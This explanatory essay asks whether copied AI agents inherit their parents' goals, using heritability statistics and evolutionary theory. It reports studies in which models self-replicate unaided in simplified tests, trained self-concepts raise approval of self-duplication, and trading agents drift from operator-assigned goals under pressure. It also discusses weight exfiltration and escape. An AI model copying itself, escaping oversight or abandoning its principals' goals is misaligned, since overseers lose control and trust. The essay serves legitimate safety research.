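# The heritability of goals in copied AI agents

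## What is copied when an AI agent copies itself?

The heritability of goals in copied AI agents is a question for both evolutionary biology and AI safety. An AI agent is a program that works towards some outcome over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as searching files, writing and running code, sending messages or spending money. Because it is software, people can copy it, and a capable enough agent could copy itself. If some goals lead agents to produce more copies than other goals do, and copies pursue the same goals as their parents, then those goals should become more common with each round of copying, even if nobody intends it. This would be natural selection. But it is far from obvious that copies do pursue the same goals as their parents. A copy might get its goal from its parent, or its instructions and situation might lead it to the same goal or a different one. Telling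 these cases apart requires knowing what an agent consists of and which parts a copy receives.

### The parts of an agent

Today's agents are built around a large language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training produces a set of *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how the model turns its input text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights ordinarily stay fixed while the agent works, and they are stored in files that a computer can copy without error.

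The rest of what shapes the agent's behaviour reaches the model as text. The operator writes instructions, usually in a "system prompt" that the model reads before anything else. Memory files hold notes from earlier sessions for the model to read in later ones. The running history records what users and the model have written in the present session, along with the result of each action. These texts and any new observations make up the *context*, which is everything the model reads while it runs.

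An agent also includes ordinary software, often called scaffolding, that repeatedly passes the context to the model, carries out the actions the model selects and feeds the results back in. Most agents also rely on outside services, such as rented servers, accounts and means of payment. Often the model itself is one of these services, because a company hosts the weights and the agent accesses them over the internet.

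The parts of an agent differ greatly in size. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the text files distinguishing one agent from another in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, take up about 50 kilobytes. It estimates that a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, some twenty million times as much.

An agent also has a working memory, the KV cache, which is not normally saved in a permanent file. As a language model reads, it computes two lists of numbers for each token at many points in its network: a "key", which works as an index to the information there, and a "value", which holds the information. It stores these in the cache, and at every later token it looks up the keys that match and draws in their values. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), when Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model by current standards, makes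 its prediction at the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. They argue that these links connect the moments of a conversation far more richly than the transcript alone could.

Copying an agent's running state doesn't require copying its cache, because the same weights will recompute the cache from the same transcript, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A different model given that transcript will build a different cache and may continue differently.

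### Ways of copying an agent

Anyone who copies an agent has to decide how much of it to copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on how to tell AI agents apart, call this the copying problem: whether to copy the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. If the agent calls a hosted model, another option is to copy the text and leave the weights where they are.

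Copying the weight file duplicates everything that training put into the model and nothing that came later. The new copy has no instructions or memories until somebody supplies them, and whoever starts it may want it to do quite different work from the original.

When an agent copies only its text files, the weights do not move. Parent and copy send their texts to the same hosted model, so they share its weights. But *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such agents can switch to another company's model. If a copy does so, its text is processed by weights that the parent never used.

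Cloning an agent's full running state also copies its history. At the instant of cloning, parent and copy are as alike as two agents can be, but they soon diverge. Language models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so their outputs may differ as early as the next word, and from then on each agent accumulates its own observations.

| Part of the agent | Copying the weight file | Copying the text files | Cloning the running state |
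|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact duplicate | No duplicate: same hosted model, or a different one | Exact duplicate, or same hosted model |
| Instructions and memory files | Absent | Exact duplicate | Exact duplicate |
| Running history | Absent | Only what the agent had saved to a file | Exact duplicate up to the moment of cloning |
| Surrounding software | Absent | Usually a fresh installation of the same software | Exact duplicate |
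| Outside services | Absent | Same services or new accounts | Same services or new accounts |

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones replicated from end to end, unaided, in Anthropic's simplified tests. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes in combining them. The tests made it easier to gain access to devices than it would be in practice, as Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* notes, so they do not show reliable replication in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence from models up to mid-2025 as only "speculative", because the two studies it found pointed in opposite directions.

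### What counts as an agent's goal

An agent's *operative goal* is the outcome its behaviour is actually directed at during a run, whatever its instructions say. We can ask whether a copy inherits this goal without settling whether AI systems really want anything.

Suppose an agent is instructed to help a company's customers and reduce the number of open complaints. For a week it answers complaints and the number falls. Then a software update lets it close complaints without answering them, and it closes hundreds this way. Its behaviour was directed at lowering the number, and helping customers was a by-product. Nobody could have known this from the instructions or from the first week, when everything the agent did was consistent with either goal. Changing the agent's circumstances distinguishes the two goals by showing which outcome its behaviour keeps returning to.

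Philosophers have developed several versions of this idea. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to describe and predict what a system does while leaving open whether it has a mind. Interpretationists go further and hold that having a desire is just behaving in ways that attributing the desire predicts well enough. Arbel and his co-authors need even less, because they ask how law could deter a harmful agent. For that, the agent only has to act like a competent goal-seeker that responds to incentives.

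Whether agents have subjective experience also makes no difference to how they evolve, because the number of copies an agent leaves depends on what it does and on what others do with it.

The behavioural definition is limited because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Some philosophers would also want to look inside the model for a representation that functions as a desire. An operative goal is therefore a hypothesis about a pattern of behaviour, and the more situations it holds in, the better supported it is. Some agents will be too erratic for any such hypothesis to fit.

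A *replication-favouring goal* is an operative goal that raises the expected number of copies an agent leaves, whether or not copying is the aim. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a fictional household in 2030, where an agent trying to improve a slow internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself to share the work. Conversely, the goal of copying oneself is not replication-favouring if the agent pursues it so clumsily that its operator shuts it down on the first day.

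### Which thing is the agent?

It is also unclear whether the household contains eighteen agents or one, because "agent" can mean the weights, one running instance, or a persona, the character that a model adopts in a given context. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) explored the conceptions that language models could have of their own identity and what these would mean for safety. Human experience is a poor guide here, and the essay *The Pando Problem* makes this point about much of the discussion of AI systems that scheme or protect their goals. Its title refers to a grove of aspens in Utah that can be counted as a forest or as a single plant, because its tens of thousands of trunks grow from one root system.

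Beckmann and Butlin survey views of what the agent is. If it is the model, it is an abstract object that behaves very differently in different contexts, so it is hard to attribute any one set of desires to it. If it is a particular piece of hardware, a single conversation may involve several agents, since one reply can come from a machine in New York and the next from one in Texas, while each machine serves many conversations at once. Many philosophers therefore prefer the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which can survive a change of model as long as the new model continues the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance a strong candidate, alongside two views based on personas.

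What counts as a copy depends on what the agent is taken to be. If the agent is its weights, copying the text files that hold its instructions and memories produces no offspring, only another use of the parent. If the agent is a persona shaped by those instructions and memories, copying the files does produce offspring, and copying the weights alone does not. If the agent is a thread, only cloning its history produces offspring. AI companies guard against models that might copy their own weights to an outside computer, but Arbel and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the agent that arranged such a theft would have escaped.

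Models' own answers do not settle what is copied, because the answers change with training even when the facts about the copy stay the same. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on several answers to what "I" refers to, using 1,200 short dialogues for each answer. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho then told each model that another deployment existed with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was itself. Before the training, fewer than 1% of responses were yes. Afterwards the figure was 70% for models trained to identify with their weights, 80% for those trained to identify with their goal, and 0% for those trained to identify with their running process.

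The training also affected what the models approved of. When asked about a proposal to duplicate their own deployment with no practical benefit, the untrained models approved in 15% of responses, and those that identified with their weights approved in 53%. Part of that rise had little to do with the deployment being their own, because approval for duplicating an unrelated system also rose, from 0% to 29%. The models were also choosing between options in a written scenario, which is quite different from an agent acting on its own initiative.

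Goals can also refer to whoever holds them, and philosophers call such goals *indexical*. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and gets no satisfaction from a friend's ascent. If an agent's goal is that *it* should be the one to help a user, the wording may be copied exactly, but in the copy "it" refers to the copy. The parent and copy would share a description of their goal but might still compete to be the one that helps the user.

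An evolutionary account requires a definition of parent and offspring in each case, because otherwise there is no way to count offspring. The definition can be given without deciding which of these things is the real agent.

### Lewontin's conditions, and the puzzle

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection. Its members must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference. The conditions don't mention genes or even living things, so people can ask whether AI agents meet them.

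Dandelions in a lawn show why selection needs inheritance to change a population. Some dandelions hold their flowers high and others keep them close to the ground (variation). The mower cuts the tall ones before they set seed and passes over the short ones (a difference in fitness). If the seeds of short dandelions grow into short dandelions (inheritance), the lawn will have shorter dandelions in a few years. But if the plants differ in height only because some stand in shade and others in sun, the survivors' seeds will grow tall or short depending on where they land, and the dandelions won't get shorter over the generations even though the mower keeps cutting down the tall ones. Biologists measure inheritance with heritability, a population statistic that expresses how well differences among parents predict differences among offspring.

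Computers copy files exactly, so copied AI agents appear to meet the inheritance condition for natural selection, but this assumes that their goals are copied along with their files. *Personality Self-Replicators* makes this assumption without offering measurements to support it. It describes a copied OpenClaw agent as running with the same personality and "quasi-goals" as its parent, and predicts that once such copying becomes common, the fittest agents will survive, spread and mutate, where a mutation is any change to their defining files.

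The part of an agent that is copied most accurately may not be the part that determines its goal. Arbel and colleagues list pretraining, reinforcement learning, instruction-tuning, system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories as sources of an AI system's objectives. The training stages shape the weights, while the prompts and memories are supplied as context. If two agents have identical weights but one is instructed to keep a shop's website running and the other to hunt for cheap flights, their operative goals differ, and the weights cannot explain the difference.

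If someone copies the first agent's weights perfectly and runs the copy in another shop, the copy may also try to keep that shop's website running. The goal may have come from the parent's instructions and memory files, copied along with the weights. Or perhaps only the weights were copied, and the new owner, who also has a website, wrote similar instructions. Comparing the copy with its parent wouldn't show which had happened, because they would resemble each other either way. To find out, one would have to give the copy to an owner with different work for it, such as a travel agent who wants trips booked, and see whether it still tried to keep a website running.

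## Why can a perfectly copied trait have zero heritability?

Nearly everyone has ten fingers, because the genes that build hands pass very reliably from parent to child. Yet the heritability of finger number in humans is close to zero. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from differences in their genes, and most people with fewer than ten fingers lost the missing ones in accidents, so their children are still born with ten.

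Inheritance is the passing of something from parent to offspring, and it can happen in a single family. Heritability is a statistic about differences across a whole population, so it has nothing to describe when everyone is the same. The forum essay *Heritability* illustrates this by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less, height somewhat less, and native language just as much as now. Eye colour therefore has high heritability, height has medium heritability, and native language has zero. The essay adds that the number of arms a person has can have low heritability, even though genes cause people to grow arms.

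So a low heritability doesn't show that genes are unimportant for a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heredity and Heritability* explains that methods for estimating heritability provide no information about how a trait develops in an individual.

The same is true of weights. If all the agents in a population have the same weights, like the one that kept a shop's website running and the one that searched for cheap flights, the heritability of their goals in the geneticist's sense is zero. It is zero even though each agent's weights were copied without error and the agent would have no goals without them.

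### Two measures of heritability

Geneticists start from the variance of a trait, which is the average squared distance of individuals from the population's mean. Some of this variance comes from differences in genes and the rest from differences in environment and from chance. *Broad-sense heritability* is the genetic share:

H² = V_G / V_P

Here V_G is the variance due to differences in genotype and V_P is the total variance in the trait. *Narrow-sense* heritability, h², leaves out the effects of particular combinations of genes because sexual reproduction breaks those combinations up. Copying a weight file keeps it intact, so broad-sense heritability is the natural measure for copied agents, with weights in place of genotype.

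Researchers usually estimate heritability in humans by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share half on average, so if identical twins are much more alike in some trait, researchers infer that genes account for many of the differences in that trait. The resulting number estimates genes' share of the differences among the people in the study, though Moore and Shenk (2016) point out that it seems to describe the portion of a trait that genes cause.

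The other measure makes no mention of genes. Plot each offspring's trait against its parent's and draw the straight line that best predicts one from the other. The slope of that line is the *parent-offspring regression*:

b = Cov(z, z′) / Var(z)

Here z is the parent's value, z′ is the average value of its offspring, and the covariance, Cov, is positive when parents above the mean tend to have offspring above the mean. If the slope for height is 0.4, a parent 10 centimetres taller than average will have offspring about 4 centimetres taller than average. (For sexual species, biologists use the average of the two parents.)

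Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, prefers the slope because the genetic share presupposes genes or something like them, and he wanted an account that could cover any system of inheritance. With ordinary genetics, the slope equals narrow-sense heritability, which lies between 0 and 1. In other systems, the slope can exceed 1, or be negative if offspring tend to be the opposite of their parents.

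Native language shows how far the genetic share of a trait's variation can diverge from the resemblance between parent and offspring. Differences in DNA explain none of the differences in which language people speak, but children almost always speak their parents' language because they learn it from the people who raise them.

### How selection changes a population

Breeders want to know how much the next generation will change if they breed only from some of the present one. The *breeder's equation* is

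R = h²S

R is the response to selection, the change in the mean from one generation to the next. S is the *selection differential*, the mean of the parents minus the mean of their whole generation, counting each parent once for every offspring it leaves. Suppose the dandelions in a lawn average 20 centimetres and the ones that escape the mower and set seed average 15. S is then –5 centimetres. If h² is 0.4, the next generation will average 18 centimetres. If height depends only on sun and shade, h² is zero and the next generation will average 20 again.

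The breeder's equation is an approximation, and the *Price equation* makes clear what it leaves out:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

The left-hand side is the change in the population's mean trait value. On the right, w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is its offspring's average trait value minus its own. E_w is an average that weights each parent by its number of offspring.

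The equation comes from subtracting the parents' mean, z̄, from the offspring mean. The offspring mean is the average of w(z + Δz) over all parents, since a parent with twice as many offspring counts twice. The difference has two terms. The first is the average of wz minus z̄, which equals the covariance of w and z because relative fitness, w, averages 1. The second is the average of wΔz.

The covariance is the *selection term*. It equals the selection differential S, the change that would follow if every offspring matched its parent exactly. The *transmission term*, E_w(Δz), corrects for offspring that don't match.

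Godfrey-Smith, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, breaks the change down further with the regression line. If the line has slope b and intercept a, and e is the error it makes for each parent, then

Δz̄ = bS + Cov(w, e) + [a – (1 – b)z̄]

The first term is the breeder's equation, in which the slope measures heritability. The middle term is non-zero when the fittest parents transmit the trait differently from the rest. The bracketed term is the change that would happen if all parents left equally many offspring.

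Either of the extra pieces can completely cancel the effect of selection. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from Robert Brandon in which a population of twelve varies in wealth. The rich leave more offspring and the parent-offspring slope is 0.74, but offspring tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. The breeder's equation predicts that average wealth will rise by about 0.08, but the population stays exactly as it was. In a second example, three short individuals and two tall ones leave one offspring each, all identical to their parent. A third tall individual leaves seven offspring, four tall and three short. Height is heritable and tall individuals are fitter on average, but the mean height doesn't change, because the parent with the most offspring passed on its height least reliably.

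Something like the second example could easily happen among agents. An agent might multiply fastest by copying only its weights, without its instructions or memories. The agents that made the most copies would then be the least likely to pass on their goals.

### Copying weights copies a reaction norm

Many water fleas clone themselves, and genetically identical ones grow protective spines or helmets when the water carries chemical traces of a predator. A mother with a helmet passes on her genotype, not the helmet itself, and that genotype produces a helmet only in some kinds of water. Biologists call a genotype's mapping from circumstances to traits its *reaction norm*.

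A language model's weights similarly fix how the agent will tend to behave in each context. The weights produce an operative goal only in a particular context, just as the genotype produces a helmet only in particular water. An exact copy of the weights has the same mapping from context to behavior, including what the agent would do in situations the parent never met. But the copy pursues the parent's goal only if that mapping produces the same goal in the copy's own context.

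Agents with exactly copied weights may still evolve, because they may have different goals and something other than the weights may pass those goals on.

Suppose all the agents in a population share the same weights but have different contexts. Each agent has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly its behaviour serves a goal that favours replication. Half score 0.2 and leave one copy each, and half score 0.8 and leave three. The parents' mean score is 0.5. Of every four copies, one has a parent that scored 0.2 and three have a parent that scored 0.8, so the parents' mean weighted by copies is (0.2 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.65. The selection differential is therefore 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15.

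Now suppose a copy keeps its parent's goal with probability q, the *transmission fidelity*. Otherwise its circumstances give it a goal afresh from the original half-and-half mix, whose mean is 0.5. The next generation's mean is then

0.65q + 0.5(1 – q) = 0.5 + 0.15q

so the response to selection is 0.15q. The copies of a parent that scored z will average qz + 0.5(1 – q), which is a straight line with slope q. The share of variance due to weights is zero at every value of q, because the weights never vary.

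| Transmission fidelity (q) | Selection term | Transmission term | Response | Parent-offspring slope | Share of variance due to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | –0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | –0.075 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |

The breeder's equation gives the right answer for this population if heritability means the slope. If it means the share of variance due to weights, the equation predicts no change, which is wrong unless q is also zero. For example, if the goals reach the copies in text files, a researcher who looked only at the weights would find no heritable variation and might conclude that selection could not change the average score, even as it rose from 0.5 towards 0.65 in one round of copying.

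The text files arguably belong in the genotype, but including them would not make broad-sense heritability a measure of whether copies inherit their parents' goals. If the text alone fixes each agent's goal, differences in text explain all the variance, and the broad-sense heritability is 1. This holds at every value of q, even when no copy receives its parent's text, because the variance share measures what causes the differences within a generation, and only the slope depends on what reaches the next one. Geneticists can usually infer one from the other because they know the rules by which genes pass to offspring. No such general rules exist for an agent's prompts and memory files, which its copier may include, leave out or rewrite.

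### The same weights, a different heritability

The share of variance due to weights also depends on which agents are in the population and where they are working. Take two models, A and B, with these scores on a replication-favouring goal:

| | Neutral circumstances | Under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the four cases are equally common, the mean is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.10. Averaged over circumstances, model A scores 0.4 and model B scores 0.6, so the variance due to weights is 0.01. Weights explain 10% of the variance and circumstances the other 90%.

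If all the agents work in neutral circumstances, the only scores are 0.1 and 0.3, and weights explain 100% of the variance. If all the agents use model A, the only scores are 0.1 and 0.7, and weights explain none of it. Neither model changes between these populations. An operator could raise the heritability of the goal from 10% to 100% just by standardising the agents' working conditions.

A heritability measured in one population therefore shouldn't be applied to another, or used to explain a difference between two populations. If half the agents of each model are in a neutral group and the other half are in a threatened group, weights explain all the variance within each group, but the difference between the groups' means, 0.2 and 0.8, comes entirely from their circumstances. Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, criticised an argument of this kind in *The Bell Curve*,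 by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. The argument went from the heritability of IQ among white Americans to the claim that Black Americans were genetically inferior in IQ. Block argued that a clear account of heritability shows this reasoning to be fallacious.

Weights and circumstances may also go together. Suppose that companies use model A only for work where it is under threat and model B only for neutral work. Model A will score 0.7 and model B 0.3, and an observer would probably conclude that A's weights favour replication more, although B scores higher than A whenever the two are in the same situation. The total variance is now

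V_P = V_G + V_E + 2Cov(G, E) = 0.01 + 0.09 – 0.06 = 0.04

where V_E is the variance due to circumstances and the last term is negative because the model with the lower scores is in the circumstances that raise scores. In an experiment, researchers could remove this term by assigning models to circumstances at random.

In these examples, model B always scores 0.2 higher than model A, but real reaction norms needn't be parallel. One model might score higher in neutral circumstances and the other under threat, and then no single number could describe which set of weights favours replication more.

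### Fidelity as a matter of degree

Richard Dawkins and David Hull began a tradition in evolutionary theory that describes selection in terms of *replicators*, things that pass on their structure faithfully apart from occasional errors. Weight files seem to be ideal replicators. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution by natural selection doesn't need replicators, only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. The same degree of resemblance may therefore be enough in one population but too little in another where all the individuals are similar.

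His book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats Lewontin's yes-or-no conditions as matters of degree. Populations can be clear ("paradigm") cases of Darwinian evolution or marginal ones, depending on several features. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains three of them. The first is the fidelity of heredity, H, which is how reliably offspring inherit an individual's characteristics. The second is how far differences in reproduction depend on individuals' own features rather than their location or luck. The third is continuity, meaning that small changes in a trait bring small changes in fitness. Evolution can't start if H is zero, because parents and offspring are then uncorrelated. If H is low but not zero, a population risks an "error catastrophe", in which inheritance is too unreliable for evolution to continue.

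Copied agents could have a very high H for their weights and almost any H for their goals. In the population with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the relevant fidelity is q, which could be 0.1 even if every weight file were copied perfectly.

Copying can also be too faithful for natural selection to work. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich apply Godfrey-Smith's scales to AI in reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They observe that selection requires copying that is faithful but not perfect, since perfect copying produces no new variants. Most computer viruses are therefore a marginal case, because some spread more than others but they don't mutate. Boudry and Friederich compare the error rate in copying digital files with that of DNA, which is no more than about one error per ten billion base pairs copied. They ask whether variation among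 AI systems would come from copying errors or from changes that designers make on purpose. Goals can also vary without any error in the files, because two exact copies can differ as soon as they enter different contexts. These differences matter to later generations only if something passes them on.

Boudry and Friederich also note that AI developers borrow improvements from one another, which makes it harder to trace which system descends from which. This makes heritability harder to define as well as to measure, because the concept assumes that we know which individual is the parent of which, as Godfrey-Smith writes in the book. An agent that takes its weights from one agent and its instructions from another has two parents, and its goal might have a slope of zero on one parent's goal and close to 1 on the other's.

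Selection can outweigh imperfect copying if it is strong enough. Frank's *Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* builds on the biologist George Williams's idea that hereditary information counts as a unit of evolution when selection outweighs the decay caused by imperfect transmission. In the example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, selection adds 0.15 to the average and transmission subtracts 0.15(1 – q), so selection has the larger effect in the first round at any q above zero. The balance shifts in later generations as the average moves away from 0.5.

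That calculation assumed the same q for every goal, which may be wrong. *Culture without copying or selection* describes a simulation of human culture in which fidelity depends on what people are transmitting. Items far from a certain attractive form change a lot at each step, while items close to it hardly change. Something similar could happen with agents if their weights make some goals easier to keep than others.

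Suppose that low scorers always pass on their goal, but high scorers do so with a probability of only 0.2, perhaps because training has made the model reluctant to pursue replication. The copies of a high scorer then average 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, and those of a low scorer average 0.2. The parent-offspring slope is 0.6, so the breeder's equation predicts that the mean will rise by 0.09. The mean actually falls by 0.03, to (0.2 + 3 × 0.56) / 4 = 0.47, even though high scorers leave three times as many copies. In the longer form of the equation, the bracket contributes –0.12, which outweighs the 0.09 from selection. Using heritability alone would therefore give the wrong direction of change, even if it were measured accurately.

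### Which measure does natural selection require?

In the simplest agent population, the parent-offspring slope predicts the response and the variance share for weights doesn't, which favours Godfrey-Smith's choice. A case in Bourrat's *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?* (2019) favours the other side. Two genetically identical individuals live at different points along a food gradient. The one with less food grows to a height of 2 and has two offspring, and the one with more grows to 4 and has four. The offspring settle near their parents, so they find similar amounts of food and grow to similar heights. Average height rises from 3 to about 3.4. Height varies, the taller individual has more offspring, and the parent-offspring slope is positive. Yet Bourrat denies that natural selection caused the rise, because the individuals differ only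 in where they live.

Many causes of resemblance can produce a positive slope, and Bourrat suggests that the variance approach may be better in some respects because it tests whether differences come from stable properties of the individuals themselves. For this reason, some geneticists treat the slope as a way to estimate heritability rather than as its definition. In his 1986 conditions for natural selection, the biologist John Endler similarly required the relationship between parents and offspring to be at least partly independent of a shared environment.

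The problem arises easily with agents. Suppose a copy that doesn't receive its parent's goal has a probability r of landing in the same circumstances as its parent and acquiring the same goal that way. Otherwise, it draws a goal from the original mix. The slope is then q + (1 – q)r. With q = 0 and r = 0.6, no goals pass from parent to copy, but the slope is 0.6, the same as with q = 0.6 and r = 0. The average score also rises by 0.09 in the next generation in both cases. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* makes a related point about culture, that the existence of practices that last for generations doesn't prove that people copy them faithfully enough for selection to work.

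Bourrat's view is also hard to apply to agents, because he counts only differences in properties that stay the same across the relevant range of environments, such as having a particular gene. An agent can change its memory file whenever it writes to it, so a goal stored there may not qualify, even if every copy received the file and acted on it. Bourrat allows that what counts as unchanging depends on how finely one describes the situation, and that a pattern of change can itself be a stable property. Someone applying his test to agents would have to decide whether a file that an agent edits every hour is a stable property of the agent or part of its environment.

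He also offers a way to settle the dispute about perfect copying, by separating what he calls the *contextual* and *pure* perspectives. The contextual perspective concerns whether natural selection plays some part in a population's evolution, which it can do even when inheritance is imperfect. The pure perspective concerns what natural selection does when no other process is at work. Inheritance must then be perfect, because every imperfect copy introduces new variation, which is mutation. For the agents that scored 0.2 and 0.8, pure selection would produce the full response of 0.15, and a smaller response would result from both selection and copies acquiring goals afresh.

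Okasha instead argued that the fundamental condition for evolution by natural selection is that parents' fitness covaries with their offspring's trait, Cov(w, z′). In the simplest agent population this covariance is 0.15q, so it leads to the same conclusion as the slope. He left out the parent's own trait because two positive covariances don't guarantee a third. Parents with high scores may leave more copies and may also tend to have high-scoring copies, even if the parents that leave the most copies don't have high-scoring ones.

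Godfrey-Smith replies with a case where the parents don't differ in the trait at all. In a version with agents, every parent scores 0.5, the parents on faster servers leave more copies, and the owners of those servers happen to give the copies instructions that raise their scores to 0.8. Okasha's covariance is positive and the average rises, but no parent left more copies because of its goal. For Godfrey-Smith, natural selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait helped to cause the differences in reproduction, and no statistical formula can replace this causal condition. The same condition excludes hitchhiking, as when people copy an agent because it is cheap to run and its unusual goal is copied too.

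Part of this disagreement is about what to call "natural selection". *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* says that the definition can always be stretched to fit cultural change, so it is better to ask how useful the label is. For copied agents, the slope is useful for forecasting the next generation as long as circumstances stay the same and inheritance has no bias of the kind in Brandon's example. It predicts poorly what would happen if someone moved the copies to different circumstances. Assigning every copy to new circumstances at random would leave the slope at 0.6 if q = 0.6 and r = 0, but would reduce it to zero if q = 0 and r = 0.6.

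## How much can an agent's goal vary while its weights stay the same?

An agent's weights may have a flat reaction norm, producing the same goal in almost any context, or a steep one, producing different goals after modest changes in context. Researchers can test this by keeping the weights fixed, changing the context and recording how the agent's behaviour changes.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

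Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise the fund's profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent received new share prices and bought and sold shares. One group of shares suited each goal, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

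The researchers then sent the agent messages that favoured the other goal, such as emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rival funds doing better. None of the messages told it to change its goal. The drift score compares its purchases with and without this pressure:

drift = φ_b – φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. Drift ranges from 0 to 1, with negative values counted as 0, and the researchers averaged it over 20 runs.

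When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, all four models drifted far from it. After 30 quarters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Agents with the emissions goal drifted less, scoring from 0.25 to 0.37. The models may have preferred low emissions, or the messages arguing for low emissions may have been more persuasive.

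The researchers also tried a stronger prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one. Drift almost disappeared. With a few extra sentences in its prompt, and the same weights and pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost abandoning the profit goal to following it closely.

In a second experiment, the agents had the emissions goal in the stronger wording but were told to pursue profit first, until the fund had grown to a certain size. They then had ten quarters to switch back to the emissions goal. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted, although the models differed greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens of context. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones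 it already held.

| Model | Drift from a plainly stated profit goal, under pressure | Return to the emissions goal after pursuing profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | Almost complete, even after 64 quarters |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift after long profit phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Bought the right shares, kept the wrong ones |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

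Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models that drifted most in the first experiment, and it drifted least in the second. The experiments differed in several ways, including the goal and the wording of the prompt, but they suggest that the models' reaction norms cross.

Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. Most of it went away when they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour their history contains, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. Giving one model another model's history also changed its drift somewhat, which matters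 for copies that receive their parent's history.

An agent that keeps buying profitable shares because its history is full of such purchases may not be pursuing profit. At the end of each run that combined a profit phase with pressure, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named something close to the wrong goal in a large majority of these runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These answers match the purchases, but an agent could also give them by describing what is in its history.

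All four models date from 2024, and the task was too easy to measure drift in the best of them. The task also tested only goals that came from a prompt, and goals that come from training might behave differently.

### Do a model's values change with its situation?

Newer studies have examined values, which are more general than the task an agent is given. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on a standard list of ten human values. They wrote 36 scenarios that each set two values against each other. In one, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism, which brings security into conflict with self-direction. The models answered neutrally, or from the point of view of someone who favoured one side, such as a security official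 or a civil-rights activist. Another model, GPT-4o, then rated on a six-point scale how strongly each answer expressed a value.

In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it, lower when it answered neutrally and lowest when it argued against it, as expected if viewpoint controls the answer. The average gap between arguing for and against was 2.46 points, ranging from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power. In a further test on two models, a prompt told the model to act as a person whose "single supreme principle" was a particular value. That value became the model's highest priority in all 20 cases, even when it had been the lowest before.

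These effects are large, but they may be weak evidence about operative goals. A model that argues like a security official when asked to is following an instruction, as a barrister does, and a closing speech is poor evidence of a barrister's own values.

Shifts that nobody asked for are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' answers to an abstract questionnaire about values with their answers to the concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, benevolence and tradition gained priority in all ten models, while conformity lost priority in nine, falling by about one point on average. When told to make an immediate, binding choice and warned that delay would bring disaster, all ten models gave more priority to security and less to hedonism. So models with different weights often shifted in the same direction when the context changed in the same way.

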